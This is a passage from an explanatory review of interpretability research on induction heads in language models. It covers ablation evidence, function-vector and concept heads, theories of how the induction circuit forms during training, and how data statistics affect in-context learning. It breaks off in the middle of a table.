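The fourth argument is based on three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters. All three meet the behavioural definition of an induction head, and two also do something more abstract.

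| Behaviour of the head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated text | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps to translate between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches lines that follow the same pattern | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the text repeats a sentence in another language, the translation head attends to the word that comes next in the earlier version. Its attention jumps around because the languages order their words differently. The head doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and the team guessed that later layers process its output further.

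For the pattern-matching head, the team wrote lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but were of a different type.

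These examples make the broad hypothesis plausible, and the team counted them only as evidence of plausibility. The team chose them because they were striking, and without ablations it is hard to know whether the model could have translated or sorted the lines just as well if these heads were removed.

### From small models to large ones

The fifth argument comes from how induction heads work. An induction head attends to earlier cases that resemble the current one and predicts the same outcome, much like the nearest-neighbour method in statistics. That method improves with more data, so an induction head should help more as the text gets longer. If earlier layers represent "cat" and "chat" in similar ways, the same circuit could match them and translate. In the two-layer attention-only model, the only other candidate the team saw was simple copying heads, which they did not consider a serious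 alternative because one-layer models also have them but gain little in-context learning.

This is a good argument that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in models of every size. It doesn't show how much they contribute, and the team could not yet reverse engineer the heads that translate or match patterns.

The sixth argument extrapolates from small models to large ones, since both go through the same phase change, reach similar scores and form induction heads. The team asked where a switch to a different mechanism would occur as models grow, and why none of their measurements showed it. The strongest objection they raised was that larger models have many more heads and room for more kinds of composition, so other composed heads might form during the same phase change and together matter more than induction heads. I think the similar scores weaken the extrapolation further,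 because a measure that hardly differs between models with two layers and 40 might not register a new mechanism.

### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran some of the missing ablations on two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured few-shot accuracy instead of falling loss.

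They ranked all heads by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent with their average outputs on unrelated text. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, that means about 10 or 31 heads. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Some of the tasks were artificial, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. In one, sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random letters had the label "Bar". In another, the model sorted pairs of words into four types, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 10 examples in the prompt for the letter task and 20 for the word-pair task.

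| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% of induction heads ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 85.9 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 86.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 76.5 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 76.8 | 73.1 |

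Guessing would get 50 percent on the letters, so ablating about 31 heads left Llama-3-8B with almost nothing from its ten examples.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gained on ordinary language tasks from having ten examples instead of none. When they ablated the top 1 percent of induction heads in Llama-3-8B, this gain fell by 63.8 percent on a test of whether sentences are subjective. Ablating random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. On a sentiment test, ablating the induction heads cut the gain by 113 percent, so the model did worse with examples than without them. The exception was hate speech detection, where ablating induction heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.

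Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. On the letter task, blocking this attention pattern in 1 percent of heads reduced accuracy to 65.3 percent in Llama-3-8B and 72.1 percent in InternLM2-20B, which is close to the effect of full ablation. The heads' contribution therefore depends mostly on this pattern.

This is good causal evidence that few-shot learning uses heads with high induction scores. However, the classification tasks have only a few possible labels, and the correct label usually appears somewhere in the prompt. A head could succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label. Blocking attention to the labels would disable both this kind of head and one that uses the labels to identify the task, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two mechanisms. Crosbie and Shutova also pointed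 out that no targeted ablation can show that a mechanism is the only one involved.

Induction heads may also rely on other heads for some of what they seem to learn from the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching heads", which carry information about the hidden rules that generated a sequence. Ablating them worsened the model's predictions and made the induction heads attend to the right tokens less often. Ablating the same number of other heads did much less damage.

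### Function vectors

Many few-shot tasks have an answer that doesn't appear in the prompt. For example, the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" contains no "small" to copy. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about the task itself.

They first ran a model on many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the final token. Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

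score = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer)

If the probability of "small" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's scores over prompts and tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, which later work calls function-vector heads. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

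Adding this one vector to the residual stream made the models perform the task even when the prompt had shuffled examples or none. The table gives average percent accuracy across six tasks, for questions the models could answer when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
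| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym of x, but did so 55.2 percent of the time when the antonym vector was added. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in later layers and doesn't simply contain the answer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently reached a similar conclusion in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), that models often compress the examples in a prompt into one vector and then use it to process the question.

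Function-vector heads can look a lot like induction heads in an attention plot because they attend mostly to the answers in the examples. But Todd and colleagues found that not all of them show the induction pattern on other texts with repeated tokens. The two kinds of head can attend to the same token and extract different information from it.

This account doesn't fully generalize. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that adding function vectors did not make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), which covers three Pythia models, divides heads that respond to the examples into "writers", which promote the task, and "cancellers", which work against it. A head that responds to the examples therefore doesn't necessarily help with the task.

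### Comparing the two kinds of head

The most direct comparison of induction heads and function vector heads is *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, both for induction and for its contribution to function vectors. The top 2 percent of heads on each score had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others.

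The scores were still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and vice versa. Removing the heads with high induction scores therefore also removes some that carry function vectors, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations without removing the top 2 percent of heads of the other kind.

Ablating induction heads hardly affected few-shot accuracy when the function-vector heads were left intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, it had about as small an effect as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the induction heads intact still lowered accuracy a lot, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

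In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, ablating induction heads affected the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the Anthropic team's score and few-shot accuracy measure "two very different things", and recommended calling the score "token-loss difference" instead.

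The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. We should therefore expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Testing partly on new tasks reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Sparing heads that score highly on both measures when removing induction heads also credits their contribution to function vectors, though they might be using induction. The results do show that large models can lose most of their purely inductive heads and still learn from examples.

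This helps explain why Crosbie and Shutova found such large effects. They did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, and their tasks with arbitrary labels seem well suited to copying.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000, before the function-vector heads appeared, so something else, possibly induction, must have supported it early on.

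How strongly a model relies on induction heads can also depend on how it gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard model with about 3 billion parameters to two alternatives. One started training with few layers and gained more by duplicating existing ones. The other applied the same block of layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

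Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores hurt both alternatives more than the standard model, on both few-shot tasks and late-token loss. Function-vector heads remained important too. The division that Yin and Steinhardt found is therefore partly specific to standard models. Kapl and colleagues also found that loss fell more along the text in the model with repeated layers than in the standard model. This was partly because its loss started higher, and it was still higher at the end.

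### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The 2022 hypothesis relied on fuzzy induction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found heads that fit that description. They looked for heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens, using words such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing".

Feucht and colleagues tested whether a head copies only the next token or carries the whole word. They used a repeating text that stopped just before "waxwing" came up again. A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely, while one that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. They transferred each head's output into an unrelated text and measured how much it raised the probability of "ax". The heads that scored highly, which they called concept induction heads, tended to attend to the end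 of the word, while ordinary, token-level induction heads attended to its first token. The two groups overlapped little in the four models tested, which had roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words to copy or translate and ablated each group of heads. In Llama-2-7B, ablating token-level heads ruined the model's ability to copy random tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Ablating concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since it can use either group of heads to do so. With 32 token-level heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as different code that does the same thing. The results for the Pythia model were less clear.

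Concept heads also differ from function-vector heads, although in each of the two Llama models the same head ranked first as both kinds. When Feucht and colleagues moved the output of the concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Moving the output of function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the answer's language but not its meaning. Translation therefore seems to need one group of heads for the meaning and another for the task.

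This supports the idea that models perform a kind of induction on meanings, but it also suggests that literal copying is a poor test for finding the heads responsible. The Anthropic team had shown that a single head can do both, but in these models one set of heads does most of the literal copying and another does most of the induction on meanings.

### Training without a reward for copying

Ablating a head in a finished model can't show whether the model needed induction to learn something else. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. If "Ada Lovelace" appears twice, for example, the model isn't trained to predict the second "Lovelace". They trained a billion-parameter model this way, leaving 31.7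 percent of tokens out of the loss, and compared it with a standard one.

The change impaired copying, as intended. At step 5,000, the standard model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for the altered model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5 percent, so the loss of training signal did not cause the drop.

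On 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer instead of finding it in the prompt, the altered model did about as well as the standard one (19.5 versus 20.6 percent). But some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one may appear in an example by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such cases, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the standard model 15.1 percent. On three tasks about whole sentences, the standard model's accuracy fell from 39.2 to 4.7 percent, which suggests that it had mostly been copying answers. With these cases excluded, both models acquired few-shot ability at similar points in training, although the altered model never went through the usual phase change.

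The in-context learning score, by contrast, jumped in the standard model, as the Anthropic team had found, and got worse over training in the altered one. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only tokens that induction could not predict. The jump in the standard model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

These results weaken the idea that few-shot learning needs the induction phase change to happen first. They don't rule out a smaller role for induction, since the altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The main comparison also used only one training run of each kind, and the accuracies were low, so a more capable model might behave differently.

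### Which parts of the hypothesis survive

The hypothesis has held up fairly well when in-context learning is defined as falling loss. The ablation and smeared-key experiments are strong evidence that induction heads produce most of the effect in small attention-only models, and Şahin and colleagues confirm that the sudden rise in the score mainly reflects copying. Induction heads also affect the score in larger models, but none of these experiments measured how much of it they account for. It therefore remains unproven that they account for the majority of in-context learning in the large models that the hypothesis was about.

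For few-shot learning, the evidence supports the narrower claim that match-and-copy heads are important when the answer is already in the prompt, especially when the labels are arbitrary. When a model has to produce a new answer, function-vector heads matter more, at least in standard models with more than a billion parameters. The relative importance of the two kinds of head changes with model size, so the few-shot results can't be extrapolated from small models. Falling loss is also not a reliable proxy for few-shot ability.

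One could still defend the broad hypothesis by counting function-vector and concept heads as fuzzy induction heads. Feucht and colleagues note that other researchers call function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads" because they seem to perform induction over abstract variables. This view has some merit, since these heads do attend to earlier examples and use information from them. But the 2022 hypothesis specified a mechanism the same as or similar to the one in the two-layer model, where keys record what came before each token. Attention to the answers in a prompt doesn't establish that mechanism, and the ablations didn't test for it.

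## How the induction circuit is assembled during training

Induction heads form within a short stretch of a language model's training, which seems odd at first because the circuit has several parts and each training step changes the weights only slightly. Most explanations start from the fact that these parts are useful only together. A previous-token head's output has no effect on the predictions unless a later head reads it. An induction head needs that information to find the right token, and finding the token helps only if the OV circuit copies it to the output.

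Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. While the other parts of the induction circuit are missing, changing one part barely affects the loss, so its gradient is close to zero and it grows very slowly. As the parts grow, they increase each other's gradients.

### A model with three numbers

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, demonstrate this with a toy model that multiplies three learned vectors. Three single numbers a, b and c show the same effect. Suppose the network needs their product to be 1:

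loss = ½(1 − abc)²

The number a then grows at a speed of (1 − abc)bc, which depends on b and c. If all three numbers start at 0.01, this speed is 0.0001. Once they have all reached 0.5, it is about 0.22, roughly 2,000 times higher. With continuous training, the numbers develop like this:

| Time | Each number | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 90.0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
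| 98.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 99.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

The loss barely changes for the first 90 units of time, and then about three quarters of the drop comes in the last 1.4 units. If b and c equal 1 from the start, however, a grows at a rate of 1 − a and reaches 0.9 after 2.3 units, with no plateau. This suggests testing real networks by supplying some parts of the circuit in finished form and seeing whether the jump disappears.

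### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network had to look up the right one earlier in the sequence. Accuracy first stalled at about 50 percent, because the network had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one was correct. It then rose abruptly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

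The team then repeated the training with some activations fixed at their ideal values from the first step, which they call clamping.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
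| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The abrupt drop disappeared only when the network had a single part left to learn. Singh and colleagues concluded that the drop comes mainly from three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the matching of queries with keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and often treated copying as easy. Studying the parts separately also helped explain delays in learning. More kinds of characters delayed matching but not copying, while more labels delayed copying but not matching.

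The clamping experiments are better evidence than checkpoint timing because clamping changes what training has to accomplish. But the team judged smoothness from the shape of the loss curves, and the circuit in these experiments had only one second-layer head. The transformer also had no MLP layers but was otherwise ordinary, and its task was much simpler than language.

When all eight second-layer heads were active, several became induction heads. The strongest one could solve the task with 98 percent accuracy by itself, and the other seven together did about as well. Networks that had only one second-layer head throughout training also learned the task, but later. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning even though the finished network doesn't need them.

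### The output is learned first

The three numbers in the toy model are interchangeable, but the parts of a real circuit are not. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, worked out an order in which they can form. They treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of input and output vectors. To store the pair (u, v), the matrix needs the term vuᵀ. If u has length 1, multiplying this term by u gives v, and multiplying it by any vector perpendicular to u gives zero. One matrix can therefore hold many pairs:

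W = α₁v₁u₁ᵀ + α₂v₂u₂ᵀ + ...

Each α is the strength of one association. The pairs interfere little when the inputs are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors with many entries are. With 128 entries, as in the team's experiments, two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 0.09. In this picture, the previous-token head's QK matrix links each position to the one before it. The induction head's QK matrix links A to "comes after A", and the output matrix links an attended B to the prediction B.

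The training sequences imitated the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters were always followed by a character chosen at random for that sequence. For example, if "t" was a trigger, it might always be followed by "s" in one sequence and "q" in another. A standard two-layer transformer with MLP layers predicted these characters, after their first appearance, with over 99 percent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent.

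Bietti and colleagues studied the order of learning in a simpler two-layer model with one head per layer. They left the embeddings and several other matrices at their random starting values, and froze some of the remaining matrices for the first 300 steps. The output matrix could learn the right associations while both attention matrices were still random, but training the attention matrices achieved nothing while the output matrix was frozen.

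An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so the output matrix receives roughly an average of the whole context. When a trigger appears for the second time, the character that should follow is certain to be in the context, while any other character may be missing. This average predicts poorly, but it is enough for the output matrix to learn copying. After that, more attention to the right character lowers the loss, so matching gets a useful gradient, and the previous-token head is learned last. This also explains how training starts. The three-number model would never change if all three numbers began at exactly zero, but in a transformer even untrained attention carries some information.

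The team proved that one gradient step on each matrix, taken in this order, is enough to create an induction head. The proof assumes unlimited data, very long embedding vectors and training of one matrix at a time. In experiments with the simpler model, the second-layer attention was also easier to learn first, but training both layers together worked better than training them one at a time in either order. More standard architectures behaved similarly, although it was harder to tell what each matrix was doing.

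### Exponentials inside exponentials

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, attributes the abrupt learning to how each part of the circuit feeds into the next. The task is again to look up a label, here among eight item-label pairs with 32 possible labels. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP classifier.

Accuracy first rises slowly, from 1/32 to about 1/8, as the network learns to pick one of the eight labels in the sequence, and then it jumps. Reddy tracked several progress measures, quantities that might show what was changing inside the network. First-layer attention to the previous token and second-layer attention to the correct label both rose at the jump. Attention to labels in general had increased earlier, so it could have been a necessary first step.

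To check this, Reddy built a small model in which three parameters control attention: one for the previous token, one for matching and one for labels in general. The jump still occurred with the third set to zero, so it doesn't require general attention to labels. The small model's progress measures closely resembled those of the full network, but its jump came earlier, shortening the slow phase.

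A further simplification replaces the classifier with a single parameter for the output step. The output then depends on a softmax whose scores depend on another softmax. In a hypothetical example, the induction head's score for the correct token is 8 times the share of attention that the previous-token head gives to the right place. Another 15 tokens score 0. If this share is 10 percent, the score is 0.8 and the correct token gets 13 percent of the induction head's attention. At 30 percent it gets 42 percent, and at 60 percent it gets 89 percent. The classifier then applies another softmax to the result. Reddy argues that this nesting creates cliffs in the loss, and that the network reaches them because it learns the three steps in sequence.

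Reddy compared the small model with a trained two-layer network, but not with a language model. Progress measures also show only correlation. Researchers often measure attention to the previous token, but Singh and colleagues found that supplying perfect previous-token attention left the jump almost unchanged.

### Twice the context takes four times as long

Reddy chose the parameters by hand. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* shows how three corresponding parameters can arise from gradient descent. Each input sequence contains N item-label pairs, followed by an item whose label the model must give. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no value matrices. It uses a single matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, and concatenates each head's output with the residual stream instead of adding it.

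If the vectors have D entries, this model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. But the paper proves that training moves them in only 19 independent directions in weight space, whatever the model's size. The proof relies on symmetry. The items are random vectors, equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating all of them doesn't change the data distribution. The average gradient therefore doesn't change either, and it can't favour one vector direction over another. It can only strengthen or weaken a few general operations, such as comparing two items or shifting a position by one.

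This proof requires that all weights start at zero and that every step use the average over all possible data, but ordinary training on random samples also produced weights with the predicted structure. Only three of the 19 directions became large: attention to the preceding item, matching, and output of the retrieved label. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in much the same way, slightly sooner.

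The paper then derives how long each of the three takes to reach a value of one half. The output parameter comes first, then matching, then attention to the preceding item. At the start, the second head returns an average over the context, in which the correct label has a weight of about 1/N. The output parameter therefore takes time proportional to N. Both layers dilute the signal for matching, so its gradient is about 1/N² and it takes time proportional to N². Attention to the preceding item follows quickly because the other two parts are then in place.

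The total time therefore grows with the square of the context length. If an induction head takes 1,000 steps to form with 32 pairs, it should take about 4,000 with 64 pairs and 16,000 with 128. The output parameter should take only twice as long each time the context length doubles. These scaling rules are for long contexts, so short ones may not follow them exactly.

The timing proof also assumes that only the three parameters can change, that all input vectors are perpendicular, and that the model always has to find the last pair, although it can't tell from the positions which pair that is. Experiments with the simplified model matched the predicted growth. The researchers also trained a standard two-layer attention-only transformer and found the same three-part structure in its final weights, but they did not test the timing law on it.

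Applying the law directly to language models would be risky because the loss in this task covers only the final answer, which always depends on the full context. A language model learns from predictions at every position, including early ones with little text before them. In Bietti and colleagues' model, which also learned from many positions, the previous-token head learned early positions much faster than late ones. A language model might build its induction heads on short stretches of text and then use them on longer ones.

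### Partial solutions can delay the circuit

A network can learn even while its loss is on a plateau. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) examined such a plateau in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They generated each training sequence from a different Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. The network had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself.

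Suppose a sequence of A's and B's mostly alternates, so each letter makes up about half of it. Predicting from single-token frequencies, or unigrams, gives B a probability of about 50 percent. Predicting from pairs of neighbouring tokens, or bigrams, also uses the current token. If B followed six of the eight earlier A's, the best estimate of the probability of B after another A is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70 percent. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before any data, all transition probabilities are equally likely.

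Two-layer attention-only transformers first gave every token the same probability, then used unigrams for a long time, and then switched quickly to bigrams. By the end, they had formed the usual two-layer circuit, with the second layer attending to every token that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it combines all the earlier cases instead of copying one. One-layer models never switched from unigrams to bigrams. Transformers with three heads per layer, trained on sequences where the next token depended on the previous two, used unigrams and then bigrams before they learned to use both previous tokens.

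The evidence suggests that the unigram stage delayed the learning of bigrams rather than helping it. Transformers trained on chains for which unigrams are uninformative learned bigrams much faster, without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

To explain this, the team analysed a minimal model with one set of weights for each layer and no softmax. At first, the gradient pushes the second layer towards correct matching, but the first layer towards the current token instead of the previous one. If the second layer changes slowly, the result is close to the unigram solution. The first layer gets a clear signal to look one token back only after matching has improved. The minimal model also predicted that the first layer would temporarily favour tokens an odd number of positions back, such as three or five, although only the previous token is useful. The team found the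 same pattern in real two-layer transformers. This is a fairly convincing check, because the finished circuit gives no reason to expect that pattern.

The minimal model did not match the transformers perfectly. It spent little or no time at the unigram solution, and the evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in the transformers. The proof that two gradient steps suffice also requires harder examples in the second step.

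### Memorised answers and rival circuits

A model can also lower the loss by memorising which tokens usually go together. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, included this possibility by extending the 19-dimensional analysis to a larger class of tasks and to models with more layers and heads. In the extended analysis, training a model with two layers of one head each stays within 28 dimensions. Of the four that matter most, three form the induction head and the fourth lets the model predict a token's usual partner from memory.

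In their experiments, the memorised answers came first. Queries that the model can answer from memory then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so they no longer help to build the induction head. If r is the share of queries with rare tokens that the model can't memorise, and v is the share of the other queries that break the usual pairing, the induction circuit's gradient shrinks to this fraction of its original size:

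r + (1 − r)v

With r = 0.10 and v = 0.05, the fraction is 0.145, so the induction circuit gets about a seventh of the gradient it would otherwise get. A competing solution, rather than missing parts, causes the delay here.

Induction circuits can also compete with each other. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the previous-token head and the induction head can occupy layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of two parameters and recorded which circuit formed. The outcome depended on more than which circuit started out strongest. For example, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 formed only if a matching parameter in the circuit in layers 2 and 3 started high.

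They suggest that the circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 support each other because they can use the same previous-token head. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the middle head for a different job. Strengthening it may suppress the circuit in layers 1 and 3, allowing the one in layers 1 and 2 to develop. This explanation fits the boundaries between the outcomes, but the team calls the competition complex and has no general rule for predicting which circuit will win.

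The theory assumes perpendicular embeddings, fixed value and output matrices within the heads, and gradients averaged over all data. It proves that a model that starts within the 28 dimensions stays there, but not that one that starts outside them moves towards them. In the team's experiments, the weights of randomly initialised attention-only transformers became more aligned with these dimensions during training.

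### Whether the jump is a true phase transition

A loss curve can look abrupt even if the underlying change is continuous, as in the three-number model. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) asked whether there is also a mathematical discontinuity. They studied only the previous-token head, which they call a copy head, in a one-layer model that has to output the token before each position.

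Their Bayesian theory calculates which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a preference for small weights, rather than following training step by step. The two main candidates are attending uniformly to all tokens and attending only to the previous one. Uniform attention is more probable with little data, but previous-token attention gains on it as the amount of data grows and eventually becomes more probable. In one setting this happened at about 300 training sequences, where the most probable attention pattern and the loss both changed discontinuously. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition.

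The result depends on softmax. In linear attention, which uses the scores directly, the model begins to attend evenly to the context and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. Lavie and colleagues confirmed both predictions by training the same small networks with Adam, a standard training method. They argue that when the transition is abrupt, as with softmax, monitoring a model would not reveal that the ability is about to appear.

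That conclusion may be too strong for induction heads in language models. The theory compares networks trained on different amounts of data rather than following one network through training. It also leaves out the second layer and assumes very large embedding vectors and strong regularisation. The result still usefully adds to the work of Singh and colleagues, who found smooth curves for matching and copying. The previous-token head might change abruptly even when the other parts are already in place.

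### What happens in language models

Evidence from language models supports the idea that the jump can happen without a special event in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the training samples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, although the induction scores rose suddenly. The heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples in the period of the jump.

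The theories explain less about what happens after the circuit forms. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three language models with about a billion parameters each. Induction appeared early, after about 6 billion tokens in one model and 10 billion in another, and most of the heads that performed it at the end of training had formed within roughly the first 1 percent. But other heads performed induction at intermediate stages, and some of the strongest of these later lost the pattern completely.

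## How training data decides when induction heads appear and whether they last

Most of the experiments on how the circuit forms used tasks that a network could solve only by looking something up in the context. In ordinary text, however, a language model can often predict the next token either from the context or from what its weights store, and the statistics of the training data affect which of the two methods it learns.

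### Two ways to fit the same data

Suppose a model sees a few labeled items and then has to label another. In the sequence "comb 3, kite 8, comb", the answer is 3. The model can learn over many sequences that combs have the label 3, which researchers call in-weights learning. It can also find the earlier comb and copy its label, as an induction head would. Both methods give the same answer if labels never change, so researchers can swap the labels to find out which one a model uses. After "comb 8, kite 3, comb", copying gives 8 and memory gives 3.

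Suppose there are 10,000 training sequences, each with eight randomly chosen pairs before the final item. If there are only ten different items, the model labels each one about 1,000 times, which makes memorising easy. Copying would fail in the 43 percent of sequences where the final item doesn't appear earlier. With 5,000 items, the model labels each one only about twice, so memorising is hard. But copying would rarely work either, since the final item appears earlier in only about 0.16 percent of sequences.

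Copying is most useful when items are rare overall but tend to repeat within a sequence. Text is often like this. Most documents never mention a particular surname, but one that does will probably mention it again. Copying also has an advantage over memory when an item's label varies between sequences. If combs have the label 3 in half of the sequences and 8 in the other half, memory alone can be right only half the time.

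### Bursts and rare classes

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested these ideas with handwritten characters. A 12-layer transformer received eight images with their labels and had to label a ninth. Each character kept its label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth image's character and one other character each appeared three times among the first eight images, so the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. The other sequences contained random characters.

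The team measured in-context learning with characters the model had never seen, randomly assigning them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence. They measured in-weights learning with familiar characters, in sequences where the final character did not appear earlier.

More bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both bursts and many characters. It also became stronger when each character could have several labels, or was drawn by 20 people instead of one. The benefit of varied handwriting surprised the team because the variation makes characters harder to recognise, but it interfered with memorising even more than with copying.

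In these experiments a model learned one method or the other, but large language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both in one model by drawing characters from a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the character with rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters, the most common character makes up about 10 percent of the data and the top ten make up 29 percent. The model memorised these ten and still used the context for new characters. This result fits the theory of Musat and colleagues, in which rare items keep the induction circuit's gradient from vanishing. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, although the best exponent for learning both methods may depend on the training setup.

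The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters, trained on the same sequences, never did better than guessing on the in-context test.

### Predicting the onset in language models

These experiments show which data favour copying, but not when induction heads will appear in a language model. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the batch size B (texts per training update), the context size C (tokens per text), the model's size and the share of texts with repeated token pairs. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text and analysed Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. They defined the onset as the point where the highest prefix-matching score of any head starts to rise sharply.

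Model size had no significant effect on the onset. The number of updates U before it follows this rule:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For example, the rule gives these values:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates before onset | Tokens before onset |
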